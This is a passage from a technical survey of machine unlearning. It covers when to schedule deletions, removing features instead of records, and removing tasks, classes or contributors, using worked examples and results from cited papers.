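For urgent cases, an operator can combine immediate removal with periodic restarts. Lubitzsch and colleagues see removing small batches of data between scheduled retrainings as the main use of unlearning in recommender systems. In the 12-request example, the operator could remove the first and second concepts from the current model as each request arrives. On the third request, the operator would go back to the original weights and remove all three concepts, then repeat the pattern. The eight immediate removals would process eight concepts and the four restarts 30, for a total of 38, less than half of the 78 needed to restart every time. Nobody would have to wait, and no model would be more than three updates from the original. None of the experiments above tested such a schedule.

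### Choosing the interval

The deadline sets the longest possible interval. Let D be the number of days allowed, P the days needed to run the deletion and check the result, and M a safety margin for a failed run. The interval T between runs must then satisfy

T ≤ D − P − M.

With 28 days for the shortest month, two days for the run and checks, and a margin of five days, T can be at most 21 days.

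Whether to wait that long depends on what a run costs and how many people are waiting. Suppose an operator retrains a recommender system in full, which takes one day, and receives two deletion requests a day:

| Interval | Days of training per year | Hours of training per request | Average wait before the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 365 | 12 | half a day |
| 7 days | 52 | 1.7 | 3.5 days |
| 21 days | 17 | 0.6 | 10.5 days |

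Moving from daily to weekly runs saves 313 days of training a year. Extending the interval from a week to the legal maximum saves only another 35 days and triples the average wait.

To balance the two, the operator has to decide how much computation it would spend to spare one person one day of waiting. Call this w, measured in hours of training. If a run takes F hours and r requests arrive per day, the combined cost per day is F/T for the runs plus wrT/2 for the waiting. It is lowest at

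T = √(2F/(wr)).

With F = 24, r = 2 and w = 0.5, this gives about seven days. With 100 requests a day, it gives about one day, so the operator would be retraining almost continuously. If the result is longer than the deadline allows, the operator has to retrain by the deadline instead.

At one request every 25 days, for example, the formula gives 49 days, which exceeds the limit of 21. On a fixed schedule, some runs would have no requests to process. The operator can instead wait for a request to enter an empty queue and run the deletion 21 days later. If requests arrive at random, each run handles 1.84 requests on average, and the operator needs about eight runs a year instead of the 15 needed to handle each request separately.

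The formula assumes that every run takes the same amount of computation, which is roughly true of retraining and of fine-tuning on the whole retain set. If the work is instead proportional to the size of the forget set, as with gradient difference, waiting saves no computation. The operator then has a reason to wait only if it finds in its own tests that several small updates damage the model more than one larger update.

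If each run restarts from the original weights and deletes every sample requested so far, the interval between runs matters far more. At two requests a day, 672 requests arrive in 48 weeks. Daily runs would process about 113,000 deletions, counting repeats, while weekly runs would process about 16,500 and runs every three weeks about 5,700. The operator therefore has good reason to wait nearly as long as the deadline allows, while blocking the affected answers. A full retraining resets the count to zero, because the new model never trained on the deleted data and its weights become the new starting point.

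## When is it better to remove a feature than the records that contain it?

Waiting to collect requests helps little when a single request affects thousands of records. Suppose a celebrity's home address leaks, people repeat it in 5,000 social-media posts, and a company trains a language model on those posts. If the average post has 100 words and the address takes up eight, 92% of the text lost by deleting the posts would be unrelated to the request. The company could instead replace the address in each post and adjust the model to match.

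Warnecke and colleagues use a leak of this kind to argue for unlearning features. A feature is one piece of information within a record, such as a column in a table or a word in an email. Deleting thousands of whole records affects every shard, so SISA saves no time. The deletion also lowers accuracy, which a smaller correction might preserve. The case for unlearning a feature is even stronger when every record has it, as with marital status in a table of credit applicants. *When Retain Constraints Conflict* (2026) therefore targets only the names and values of the unwanted columns.

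Whether a correction is enough depends on what the person wants removed. The celebrity has no claim to the rest of the posts, but Ana, who withdrew from a medical dataset, wants her entire record deleted, so correcting it would not be enough.

### Correcting records instead of deleting them

Warnecke and colleagues' method has four steps:

1. The operator finds every training record that contains the unwanted information. These records form the set Z.
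2. The operator makes a corrected copy of each record, for example with random digits in place of a credit card number. The copies form the set Z̃.
3. The program computes the gradient of the loss on every original and every corrected record, using the model's current weights.
4. It moves the weights so that the model fits the corrected records better and the originals less well.

The first-order update does this in a single step:

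w_new = w − τ × (Σ ∇ℓ(z̃, w) − Σ ∇ℓ(z, w)).

The first sum covers the corrected records in Z̃ and the second covers the originals in Z. The operator must choose the small constant τ. The second-order update replaces τ with the inverse Hessian H⁻¹. If Z̃ is empty, both updates become the deletion updates described earlier.

Correcting a record takes two gradients and deleting it takes one, so correction takes no less computation than deletion by the same method. Its advantage is that it changes the model less. For convex losses, the bounds on the gradient residual depend on the number of records and on M, a limit on how much the correction changes each record. Halving M halves the first-order bound and quarters the second-order one.

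### A spam filter with two words

A small logistic regression shows how the updates work. Suppose a spam filter looks for only two words, "prize" and the name "Nadia". Each counts as 1 if it appears in an email and 0 if it doesn't, and the probability of spam is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), with s = w₁ × prize + w₂ × Nadia.

The filter trains on 1,000 emails that all contain "prize". Of the 900 that don't mention Nadia, 600 are spam. Of the 100 that do, 20 are spam. Training gives w₁ = 0.693 and w₂ = −2.079, which reproduce the spam rates of 67% and 20%.

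Nadia then asks the operator to remove her name. The gradient for one email is (p − y) times its features, where y is 1 for spam and 0 otherwise. The gradients for the 100 original emails add up to zero, because the filter predicts 20% and 20 of them are spam. Setting the name to zero raises the prediction for the same emails to 67%, and the gradient for w₁ then adds up to 66.7 − 20 = 46.7. The Hessian has the rows (216, 16) and (16, 16), and the top-left entry of its inverse is 0.005, so the second-order update lowers w₁ by 46.7 × 0.005, or about 0.233.

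| | w₁ | Predicted chance of spam for "prize" |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the name | 0.490 | 62.0% |
| Second-order update | 0.460 | 61.3% |
| First-order update, τ = 0.001 | 0.646 | 65.6% |
| First-order update, τ = 0.01 | 0.226 | 55.6% |
| Retraining without the 100 emails | 0.693 | 66.7% |

The second-order update comes close to the result of retraining without tuning, while the first-order update can fall short or overshoot. Deleting the emails removes 80 legitimate ones that contain "prize", so the filter treats the word as too strong a sign of spam.

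After the update, the operator can delete the input for the name. In a linear model, an input that is always zero contributes nothing, whatever its weight, so training on a column of zeros gives the same model as training without the column. This also holds for a neural network whose first layer takes weighted sums of its inputs.

Deleting a feature's weight without updating the others gives a different model from retraining without the feature. *Unlearning to Protect* (2026) describes a method that sets a feature's first-layer weights to zero without retraining. In the spam filter, that would leave w₁ at 0.693, whereas training without the name would have given 0.490.

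### Names, web addresses and personal details

Warnecke and colleagues first tested their updates on logistic regression, using four datasets. They removed words associated with personal names from a spam filter trained on 33,716 emails. They also took a malware detector trained on 49,226 Android apps and removed web addresses found in those apps. In the other two tests, they kept the columns but changed values for selected people. They replaced marital status, sex and race with zero in Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, and did the same with age, sex and body mass index in a diabetes dataset of 768 people. Zero is a questionable replacement for body mass index, because it is impossible and a model may not treat it as missing.

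The team averaged the results over 100 random selections of features. On three of the four datasets, the second-order update left a gradient residual about ten times smaller than any other approximate method. Average running times, in seconds, varied widely:

| | Malware | Spam | Adult | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 6.82 | 1.52 | 2.94 | 0.0067 |
| SISA, five shards | 1.51 | 0.56 | 1.65 | 0.0296 |
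| Fine-tuning | 1.03 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.0006 |
| Second-order update | 0.63 | 5.42 | 0.03 | 0.0002 |
| First-order update | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |

(The paper gives the first-order time for spam as 0.04 milliseconds, but its speed-up factor of 38 implies 0.04 seconds.)

On the malware detector, the paper's running times show that the second-order update was about 11 times faster than retraining and the first-order update about 340 times faster, but the paper lists these speed-ups as 4 and 90. On the spam filter, the second-order update took more than three times as long as retraining. That model has 4,902 features, compared with 2,081 for malware, so its Hessian is more than five times as large.

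Without certification, removing or changing up to 120 features lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on every dataset. A small neural network did equally well. Certification lowers accuracy much more, because the noise that hides the residual has to grow with the number of features. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the second-order update stayed close to retraining for up to 60 features, while most other methods lost accuracy at 20 or fewer. The decline was steep for spam and malware, where the operator removes whole columns that affect many records. The guarantee for removing features requires a convex loss, as do those for deleting records, and every further request uses more of the same budget.

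*Feature Unlearning* (Yang, Li and Wang, 2025) avoids choosing a replacement value by shuffling the unwanted column at random among the records and then fine-tuning the model on the result. In the spam example, Nadia's name would appear in 100 random emails, so it would no longer help predict which are spam. On six tabular datasets, this was about ten times faster than retraining, with nearly the same accuracy. But each pass of fine-tuning covers the whole dataset, whereas the first-order update needs only the affected records.

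### A memorised telephone number

The second experiment used the earlier example of an invented telephone number in *Alice in Wonderland*, where sharding gained nothing. The model had 3.3 million weights and wrote text one character at a time. To remove the number, the team replaced its digits with words from the book, such as "into the garden". Such a model treats each character both as an input for predicting later ones and as a label to predict, so replacing the digits changed features and labels together.

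They measured memorisation by exposure. For a number s among all possible numbers Q of the same length,

exposure(s) = log₂|Q| − log₂ rank(s),

where the number that the model finds most likely has rank 1. For a five-digit number, exposure ranges from 0 to 16.6. The paper reports values between 43 and 109 for the original model, higher than the formula allows for numbers of those lengths, presumably because the team estimated ranks from a sample. The values after unlearning are easier to interpret. Both updates brought exposure below 0.001. Fine-tuning left it between 31 and 57, so an attacker could still have extracted the number.

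After 15 digits were replaced, the model completed "My telephone number is" with "the book!", which was neither the original number nor its replacement. The first-order update was about a thousand times faster than retraining. The second-order update was 28 times faster, even though it ran on a CPU and retraining ran on a GPU. Accuracy fell only slightly when the number affected fewer than 1,000 points in the text, and fell further when it affected more.

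The leaked address would be harder to remove. The telephone number always appeared in the same sentence, which the team tested. People who share an address write it in many ways, and the operator has to find all of them before correcting anything. Warnecke and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find leaks. Checking the result is also more work. *Scrub It Out!* (2025), which deals with language models for computer code, counts a string as memorised if any text that preceded it in training makes it the model's most likely continuation. In its example, a copyright line with a programmer's name leads the model to complete the email address. By that standard, the company would have to test whether the model produces the address after the opening words of each of the 5,000 posts.

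### Flipped labels

The third experiment simulated an attack that swapped labels in CIFAR-10, so that some cats were labeled as trucks and some trucks as cats. The photographs themselves were fine, so deleting the records would again waste good data. The attack lowered the accuracy of a network with 1.8 million weights by about 10% from its usual 87%.

With 2,500 flipped labels, fine-tuning and both updates restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. Fine-tuning and the first-order update took about ten seconds, the second-order update took 20.8 seconds, and retraining took more than 15 minutes. With 10,000 flipped labels, a fifth of the training set, none of the three faster methods repaired the model adequately. SISA was the only method unaffected by the number of flipped labels, because it retrained every shard on the corrected data, but it had the lowest accuracy and saved no time.

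Memory limits forced Warnecke and colleagues to correct labels in batches of 512, so correcting 10,000 takes 20 updates. A large correction can therefore require a sequence of updates, as a series of deletions does. They consider thousands of labels manageable but say their method cannot handle changes to millions of records. Gu, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Ferrari*, call such updates impractical when participants train a shared model without pooling their data, because the other participants would have to take part in each update.

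### When other features reveal the same thing

Zeroing a feature doesn't remove what correlated features reveal. Suppose each of the 100 emails that name Nadia also contains her street, and no other email does. A filter retrained without her name would give the street a weight of −2.079 and classify every email exactly as before. Deleting the emails would work better here because it removes both the name and the street.

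Mazhar and Galhotra (2025), in *CAFÉ*, argue that retraining is the wrong standard for removing a feature, because the feature can still affect predictions through other inputs. In their example, a bank's model predicts defaults from inputs that include an applicant's location and commute distance, and a new policy forbids the use of location. Suppose the bank removes the location column and the retrained model adds 0.1 percentage points of risk for each kilometre of commuting. If an applicant moves house and their commute grows from 5 to 45 kilometres, their predicted risk still rises by four points. A test that changes the location but holds the commute at 5 kilometres finds no effect.

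CAFÉ tests a model by changing the feature and everything that follows from it. The person running the test first declares which features depend on the target. For each person in the test data, the program sets the target to one value and then another, recalculates the dependent features each time, and compares the model's predictions. The remaining influence is

I = average of |M(x₁) − M(x₀)|,

where M(x₁) and M(x₀) are the two predictions. Taking absolute values stops an increase for one person from cancelling a decrease for another.

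Mazhar and Galhotra applied this to two simulated datasets where they knew the true relationships. Retraining without the target's column left 84% of its influence in one and 93% in the other. SHAP, a popular tool that estimates how much each input contributes to a prediction, reported zero in every case. The team then removed columns from Adult, retraining the model each time:

| Removed column | Estimated influence remaining |
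|---|---|
| Education | 32% |
| Education and occupation (influence of education) | 27% |
| Education, using a random forest instead of a neural network | 52% |
| Sex | 94% |

Sex kept nearly all its influence because another column records whether someone is a husband or a wife. Removing occupation, the strongest stand-in for education, barely reduced education's influence, which suggests that many columns carry it.

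The Adult figures are less certain than the simulated ones because they depend on an assumed order in which the variables affect one another, and nobody knows the true values. To get a model with none of the target's influence, the team retrained without the target or any variable that comes later in the assumed order. For sex, that means dropping education, family status, employment, working hours and capital, which would leave little to predict income from.

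In the same tests, Warnecke and colleagues' first-order update shrank the influence of every feature in the simulated datasets by a factor of 20 to 55, including features the model was supposed to keep using. A badly chosen τ could explain this. In another simulation, the target feature's average influence fell by 30%, but its influence on one group that it had barely affected before rose from 0.07 to 0.28. An operator who checked only the average would miss this increase.

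*Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning* (2026) found a similar difference between groups in a model that predicts heart disease. After the model was retrained without body mass index, the feature still influenced predictions through blood pressure, much more strongly for older people.

Removing information can also leave a model needing a feature it never learned. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) shows this for deleted records, using a small model with a simple shortcut and a more complicated pattern that depends on whether two inputs match. On the full data, only the shortcut helps prediction. After a small group of records is deleted, the pattern becomes useful and a retrained model learns it. An unlearning method that starts from the old weights can miss the pattern, because suppressing what the model has already learned does not create a new feature.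 Removing an important column could cause the same problem.

### Features without a column

An operator can remove a feature from a table by setting its column to zero, but an image has no column for "open mouth". Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Forget Too Much*, tried to remove such features from networks trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "bald" and "smiling". They first showed that deleting photographs doesn't work. When they deleted every photograph of an open mouth and fine-tuned a baldness classifier on the rest, the classifier could still learn about mouths from the closed ones. Deleting the closed-mouth photographs as well left no data.

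If the dataset labels the unwanted feature, their method trains two additional networks. One, the remover, edits each photograph. The other, the adversary, tries to detect the feature in it. The remover minimises

β × (change to the photograph) + (classifier's loss) − λ × (adversary's loss),

so it learns to hide the mouth from the adversary while keeping the photograph useful for recognising baldness. The program alternates between training the remover and fine-tuning the classifier on the edited photographs. A larger λ or a smaller β removes the feature faster but makes the classifier less accurate.

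If no labels exist, the team trains another network so that groups of its internal filters respond to different parts of a face. The operator picks the group that responds to mouths, blanks out the pixels it highlights, and fine-tunes the classifier on what remains. This works for features with a definite shape but not for attributes such as youth.

When the method used labels, the adversary became steadily worse at detecting the feature, while the baldness classifier's accuracy hardly changed. This is weak evidence that the classifier forgot anything, because the adversary examines the edited photographs, not the classifier's weights. The test of the method without labels was more informative. Removing mouths left accuracy on baldness almost unchanged but substantially reduced accuracy on smiling, as it should if the model had stopped using mouths. An operator can therefore expect to lose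 accuracy when removing a feature that the model's task depends on.

The team also trained three classifiers on deliberately skewed data. One learned to recognise open mouths from 36,000 photographs, of which 32,000 showed either a woman with her mouth open or a man with his mouth closed. Removing the biasing feature gradually reduced two standard measures of unfairness in all three classifiers, with little loss of accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did not reduce them.

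Later work has tried simpler methods. Yang and colleagues applied shuffling to CelebA by swapping noses and eyes between photographs, then fine-tuned a model that classifies people by gender. The model's retention score, which compares its test accuracy with that of a retrained model, averaged 97.3% after 20 passes through the data and 99.1% after 100.

In image generators, it can be unclear which feature a request refers to. *UNO* (2025) removed the attribute "male" from a generator that originally produced about 29% male faces. The method turned male faces into female ones, but it also made some already female faces look more feminine. When the request was to forget men with dark hair, the generator changed their sex and kept the hair. Changing the hair colour instead would also have removed the combination, and would have left the generator able to draw men.

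Mazhar and Galhotra tested a model that looked for a lung abnormality in 2,000 chest X-rays. Its predictions were affected by a hidden feature, the hospital where the patient was scanned, because each hospital's scanner gave the images a different look. Switching hospitals changed the original model's output by 0.219 on average. Deleting the hospital's name from the data reduced this to 0.037. Training on the same X-rays in both scanner styles reduced it to 0.013, and LEACE, which erases a concept from a model's internal representation so that no linear classifier can detect it, reduced it to 0.015.

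In a second version of the test, the scanner style was only correlated with the hospital, so switching hospitals did not change the images. After the team removed the hospital's name, the hospital no longer influenced the predictions, but a simple classifier could still often identify it from the model's internal representation. That would be enough for a hospital that only wants its diagnoses not to depend on where a patient was scanned, but it would not keep the location secret from someone with access to the model.

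## Can a task, a class or one contributor's data be removed as a unit?

Some deletion requests cover more than a single record or feature. They might cover everything an AI tutor learned from one student, or a publisher's whole archive. The difficulty of fulfilling such a request depends mostly on whether the operator prepared for it. In ordinary training, the student's lessons change the same weights as all the other data, so the operator can later only estimate what to remove. An operator who confines the lessons' influence to a separate part of the model can delete that part.

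### Subtracting a task from the weights

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, proposed a simple estimate for models trained in the ordinary way. The operator first fine-tunes the model on the task it should forget, which makes it better at that task. The resulting change in the weights is the task vector:

τ = w_tuned − w₀,

where w₀ stands for the original weights. The operator then moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

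w_new = w₀ − λτ.

Suppose a model has two weights, (1, 2), and fine-tuning it to read handwritten digits changes them to (1.4, 1.9). The task vector is the difference, (0.4, −0.1). To remove the task, the operator multiplies this vector by a factor λ and subtracts the result from the original weights. With λ = 0.5, the new weights are (0.8, 2.05). The operator chooses λ by testing several values on held-out data. Computing each task vector takes one fine-tuning run and one subtraction per weight.

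The team tested this on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, using eight tasks such as reading house numbers and recognising traffic signs. For the largest model, average accuracy on the unwanted task fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the unwanted task further, to 3.9%, but also cut ImageNet accuracy to 16.3%. A random change of the same size lowered ImageNet accuracy to 72.9% too, but left accuracy on the unwanted task at 60.9%. This suggests that the size of the change caused the small loss on ImageNet, and that its direction caused most of the loss on the unwanted task.

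In the language model GPT-2 Large, subtraction cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how poorly a model predicts each next word, rose from 16.4 to 16.9.

These experiments suppress an ability without deleting any particular data. CLIP could do the eight tasks to some extent after general training on images and captions. Nobody identified the records responsible, so there is no forget set and no model retrained without it for comparison.

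If an operator fine-tunes a model on a student's lessons and changes nothing afterwards, subtracting the whole task vector restores the original weights exactly. Subtraction is no longer exact if the operator has since trained the model on anything else, because that training started from weights the lessons had changed.

### When subtraction harms other tasks

Ilharco and colleagues found that the vectors of different tasks are usually close to perpendicular, so subtracting one hardly moves the weights along another. Vectors of similar tasks overlap more, and the largest overlaps were between digit-reading tasks and between two tasks that use satellite images.

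In the two-weight example, suppose the task vector for house numbers is (0.2, 0.4). Subtracting half of the handwriting vector also moves the weights backwards along the house-number vector by a tenth of that vector's length. If the house-number vector were (0.1, 0.4), the two vectors would be perpendicular and this movement would be zero.

In *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested related tasks directly. Both tasks were to tell odd digits from even ones, in datasets where the digits were red or green. They added the first task's vector to the original model, then added λ times the second task's vector, so a negative λ subtracts that vector. The table shows the λ between −1 and 2 that gave the largest gap in accuracy between the two tasks.

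| Relation between the tasks | Best λ | Accuracy on the task to keep | Accuracy on the task to forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated: colour is a clue in only one dataset | −0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% |
| Opposed: the colours have opposite meanings | −1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% |
| Aligned: the colours have the same meaning | 0 | 95.2% | 90.5% |

When the tasks were aligned, the best choice was to subtract nothing. At λ = 0, the model had not been fine-tuned on the second task, but it could still do it because training on the first task had taught it the same thing. An operator who judged deletion by the model's remaining ability would keep trying to remove data that the model had never seen.

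The 5.0% accuracy on opposed tasks doesn't show forgetting either, because a model that answers an odd-or-even question wrongly 95% of the time still has the information, and anyone can recover it by reversing the answers. Li and colleagues prove that subtraction can work for unrelated and opposed tasks, but only for a simplified one-layer transformer.

The original method needs models with the same architecture, and its tests used only models fine-tuned from the same starting weights. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) transfers task vectors to different models. Subtracting the full transferred vector (λ = 1) lowered accuracy on the unwanted task by 35.2 percentage points, but also lowered it by 4.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 6.7 on ImageNet. Subtracting half the vector (λ = 0.5) lowered accuracy on the unwanted task by 23.0 points, with losses of 1.0 and 1.7 on the other two. That is about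 two thirds of the forgetting for roughly a quarter of the damage. Beyond λ = 1, accuracy on all three tasks fell at about the same rate, so further subtraction only made the model worse.

### Removing a class is different from removing a person's records

Removing a class means removing every record with a given label, such as all photographs of dogs. A concept also covers many records, but usually nobody has a complete list of them. Van Gogh's style can appear in museum catalogues, in imitations and on a poster in the background of a holiday photograph. Many methods for image generators therefore start from the concept's name instead of a list of records.

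A request to delete named records may cover different data from a class. Suppose a collection has 5,000 photographs of dogs, and Ana contributed 30 photographs, 20 of which show her dog. Removing the whole dog class would delete 4,980 photographs that she didn't ask about and leave ten of hers. If only her 30 photographs were removed, the model would still recognise dogs, probably including hers.

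The tests for success differ too. A classifier retrained without dogs should never answer "dog". But an operator can get the same result by disabling that output while dog photographs continue to influence all the other weights, so the absence of "dog" answers is weak evidence of deletion. Removing whole classes also doesn't protect a model from a long series of requests, as the failures under repeated class removal showed.

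### A test of class removal with shards

An operator who expects to remove classes can arrange the training data to reduce retraining. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (Mahi, Ferdous and colleagues, 2026) adapts SISA to do this for the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. Ordinary SISA spreads each class over all the slices of a shard, so removing the dog class would mean retraining every slice. The adapted version puts each class in a single shard and fills the slices one class at a time.

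A sub-model trained on one set of classes after another forgets the earlier ones, so the team repeated 30% of the earlier images in every new slice. Each sub-model also covers only its own classes, so the team trained a gating network to choose the sub-model for each image.

With two shards of three slices, the results were as follows:

| | Single model | Sharded model with gating |
|---|---|---|
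| Initial training | 77.8 seconds | 95.5 seconds |
| Accuracy before removal | 81.7% | 73.1% |
| Retraining to remove a class | 69.9 seconds | 17.3 seconds |
| Accuracy after removal | 75.8% | 70.1% |

Retraining was four times faster, but the model was less accurate from the start. Every image of the removed class counts as an error in the accuracy after removal. If that class makes up a tenth of the test images, the two models got about 84% and 78% of the other images right.

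Arranging the slices by class saved very little time. A simpler version that spread classes over all the slices took 18.7 seconds, so most of the speed-up came from retraining only one shard. With three shards of three slices each, the simpler version took 10.2 seconds and the final one took 11.2, but the simpler version was much less accurate.

Mahi and colleagues call the removal exact because the model never answered "dog" afterwards. However, they did not retrain the gating network, which had been trained on dog photographs to choose a shard. They argue that this network stores only shard labels, but the photographs still influenced its weights, so exact removal would require retraining it too.

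### A temporary network for each task

A system can also have separate parts for different tasks. In the design by Liu and colleagues, the user says in advance whether the system should learn a task permanently or temporarily. Their example is a household robot that learns to help with someone's medical treatment. After recovering, the person wants no trace of the treatment to remain when a friend visits.

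For a permanent task, the system trains its main network on the new task and on stored examples from earlier tasks, so that it doesn't forget those earlier tasks. For a temporary task, it copies the main network and trains only the copy. If the user later asks it to forget the task, it deletes the copy and the task's stored examples. If the user decides to keep the task, the system trains the main network to reproduce the copy's outputs and then deletes the copy.

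Deletion takes almost no computation, but each temporary task needs a full extra network. On CIFAR-100 split into five tasks, average accuracy on the remaining tasks was 63.9%, compared with 66.7% for DER++, which trains one network on all the tasks in turn. On the three easier benchmarks, the gap was about one percentage point or less. These comparisons don't include a network trained on all the tasks together.

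To test forgetting, the team trained several systems that learned and then forgot a task, and several that never learned it. They paired systems from the two groups, compared their outputs on that task, and counted the pairs that differed no more than the systems that never learned it differed from each other. On CIFAR-100, 96% of the pairs met this standard. For DER++, which the team had trained to guess at random on the forgotten task, none did.

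The design is exact only if the main network never rehearses examples from temporary tasks. The published pseudocode does not exclude them, so if the team's program followed it literally, some information about a temporary task could have reached the main network before that task was deleted.

### Layers that an operator can switch off

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, use the layers of a single network as separate parts. Their system, S³T, divides the fine-tuning data into shards and slices, as SISA does. It freezes the original model and trains small adapters, one layer at a time:

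1. The program trains the adapter in the last layer on slice 1.
2. It freezes that adapter and trains the one in the layer before on slices 1 and 2.
3. It continues in this way, adding one slice for each new adapter.

The third adapter depends only on slices 1 to 3. If someone deletes a record from slice 3, the operator switches off the third adapter and all later ones. The first two don't depend on that slice, so they can stay in use without retraining.

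A deletion from slice 1 would disable every adapter, so the team trains several copies with the slices in different orders. With four slices, the orders might be 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. After a deletion from slice 1, the last copy still has working adapters for slices 2, 3 and 4. If the next deletion is from slice 2, the third copy still has working adapters for slices 3 and 4. The system retrains from scratch only when no shard has a usable adapter left.

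If deletions fall on slices at random, a system with m shards, L slices per shard and B different orders lasts for about

mL × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(mB))

requests. B can be at most L in this formula, because further orders don't postpone retraining. With five shards and four slices, one order lasts for about 46 requests and four orders last for about 72. One order corresponds to a SISA system that falls back on old checkpoints instead of retraining, and in the team's experiment such a system failed after about 40 requests.

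Fine-tuning layer by layer reduced accuracy only slightly. Llama-2-13B scored 51.6% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, compared with 51.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Over 1,000 deletion requests on CIFAR-10, SISA took 2.8 times as long as S³T to process the deletions, and retraining after every request took 25 times as long. However, using four orders requires roughly four times as much initial training, and accuracy declines as the operator switches adapters off. A single deletion can take a quarter of a shard's data out of use until the next retraining.

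### Leaving one model out of a merger

Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, train a model so that each contributor's data can later be subtracted exactly. They fine-tune a separate copy of the original model for each contributor, average the resulting task vectors, add the average to the original weights and discard the copies. To delete a contributor's data, the operator retrains that contributor's copy and removes its task vector from the average.

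Suppose three contributors change a weight by 0.3, 0.6 and −0.3, an average of 0.2. Removing the second contributor's change gives (3 × 0.2 − 0.6)/2 = 0, the average of the other two. Nothing else needs to change, because no contributor's training started from another's result. But retraining must reproduce the removed contributor's discarded weights exactly, which requires the same random seed, software and hardware. The operator also has to keep each contributor's data until that person asks for deletion.

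The team calculates that deleting 500 contributors one after another means retraining on 499 contributors' datasets with merging and about 125,000 with joint training, counting repeats. The advantage is smaller when measured in training steps. Each separate copy takes 20 steps, while a jointly trained model takes at most 800 in total, so merging makes each deletion up to 40 times faster. However, the initial training for 500 contributors takes 10,000 steps with merging, instead of 800. If joint training needs all 800 steps each time, merging takes fewer steps overall after about 12 deletions.

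Simple averaging works badly with many contributors. Merging the models trained for 200 of TOFU's invented authors produced a model that answered questions about them no better than the original model did. SIFT-Masks addresses this by assigning each weight a random direction, up or down, before training. Each contributor's copy of the model can then move a weight only in that direction or leave it unchanged. The system stores a mask for each contributor that records which weights their copy changed. When that contributor uses the model, the system applies the averaged changes only to those weights.

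Because the directions don't depend on anyone's data, deleting one person doesn't affect the other masks. Each mask takes a thirty-second of the space of the weights it covers, so 500 masks need as much storage as about 16 models. The team also used small adapters to merge 2,500 Reddit users, with the task of identifying which forum a comment came from:

| | Accuracy | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| A separate adapter for every user | 86% | 95 GB |
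| Merging with masks | 82% | 3 GB |
| Joint training | 74% | 0.04 GB |
| Merging without masks | 59% | 0.04 GB |

Masks beat joint training here partly because they adapt the model to each user, and users may post similar comments in different forums. But joint training was more accurate on programming questions, where users' data was more similar.

### Experts for separate owners

A mixture-of-experts model contains several blocks of weights, called experts, in each layer, and a small router selects which experts process each piece of text. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) have each data owner train a separate expert on its own data. Every owner adds its expert to the same public model, which has seven billion parameters and stays frozen during training. This shared starting point helps the experts work together even though the owners never pool their data.

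Each owner also trains a list of numbers, r, that describes its kind of text. For an input x, the router calculates a score r·x for every expert, selects the four highest and combines their outputs:

y = Σ p_i × M_i(x), summed over the selected experts,

where M_i(x) is the output of expert i and p_i is a weighting based on its score. When an owner withdraws, the operator deletes its expert and its r. The other experts stay the same, so the order of withdrawals doesn't matter and errors don't build up. The model does lose whatever the departed expert contributed. In one test, removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly affected unrelated tasks.

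With eight experts, including the public one, the model has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion of them for each piece of text. A smaller version, with three owners, averaged 46.7 on a range of tests, compared with 36.9 for the public model alone. A jointly trained model that used the same data and twice the computation as the smaller version averaged 51.5. Another jointly trained model, which used the same computation as the smaller version but only half the data, averaged 46.3.

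An optional step raises FlexOlmo's average to 47.8 but complicates deletion. Each owner selects public documents that resemble its own data, and the operator uses them to adjust all the router's lists together. If an owner later leaves, the remaining lists may still reflect its presence. Removal would be exact only if the operator restored the unadjusted lists or repeated the adjustment without that owner.

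Other expert designs share more weights. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) averages the contributors' weights outside the expert blocks, so deleting one contributor's block leaves part of that contributor's influence in the average. The paper recommends keeping the full average only where perfect unlearning isn't necessary.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) trains a model to move hazardous knowledge into removable experts. The developer can then give authorised users the full model and release a version without those experts. Removing the experts matched the strongest conventional unlearning methods only when followed by a light unlearning step, presumably because some of the knowledge remained elsewhere in the model.

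The four main designs compare as follows:

| | Unit | Work per deletion | Storage | Condition for exact removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary networks | One task | Delete a network | A full network per temporary task | The main network never rehearses temporary tasks |
| S³T | One slice of data | Switch off adapters; occasionally retrain | A set of adapters per shard and slice order | The request concerns only fine-tuning data |
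| Merging with masks | One contributor | Retrain one copy | One merged model and a mask per contributor | Retraining reproduces the old weights |
| FlexOlmo | One owner's dataset | Delete an expert | An expert per owner | The operator has not adjusted the router jointly |

### When a request crosses the boundaries

All four designs require the operator to choose the boundaries before training. This suits the tutor, because the operator knows before the first lesson which data belongs to the student and that the course will end. But if a user of the robot calls a task permanent and later changes their mind, the system can't remove it from the main network. Similarly, a model with one expert per hospital makes it easy to remove one hospital's data, but not the data of a patient who visited three hospitals.

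If a person's records don't follow the boundaries between a model's parts at all, they can affect many parts. If a model has 20 equal parts and someone's 12 records are assigned to them at random, the records affect an average of 20 × (1 − 0.95¹²), or about nine parts. Deleting all nine would remove almost half of what the model learned from the divided data.

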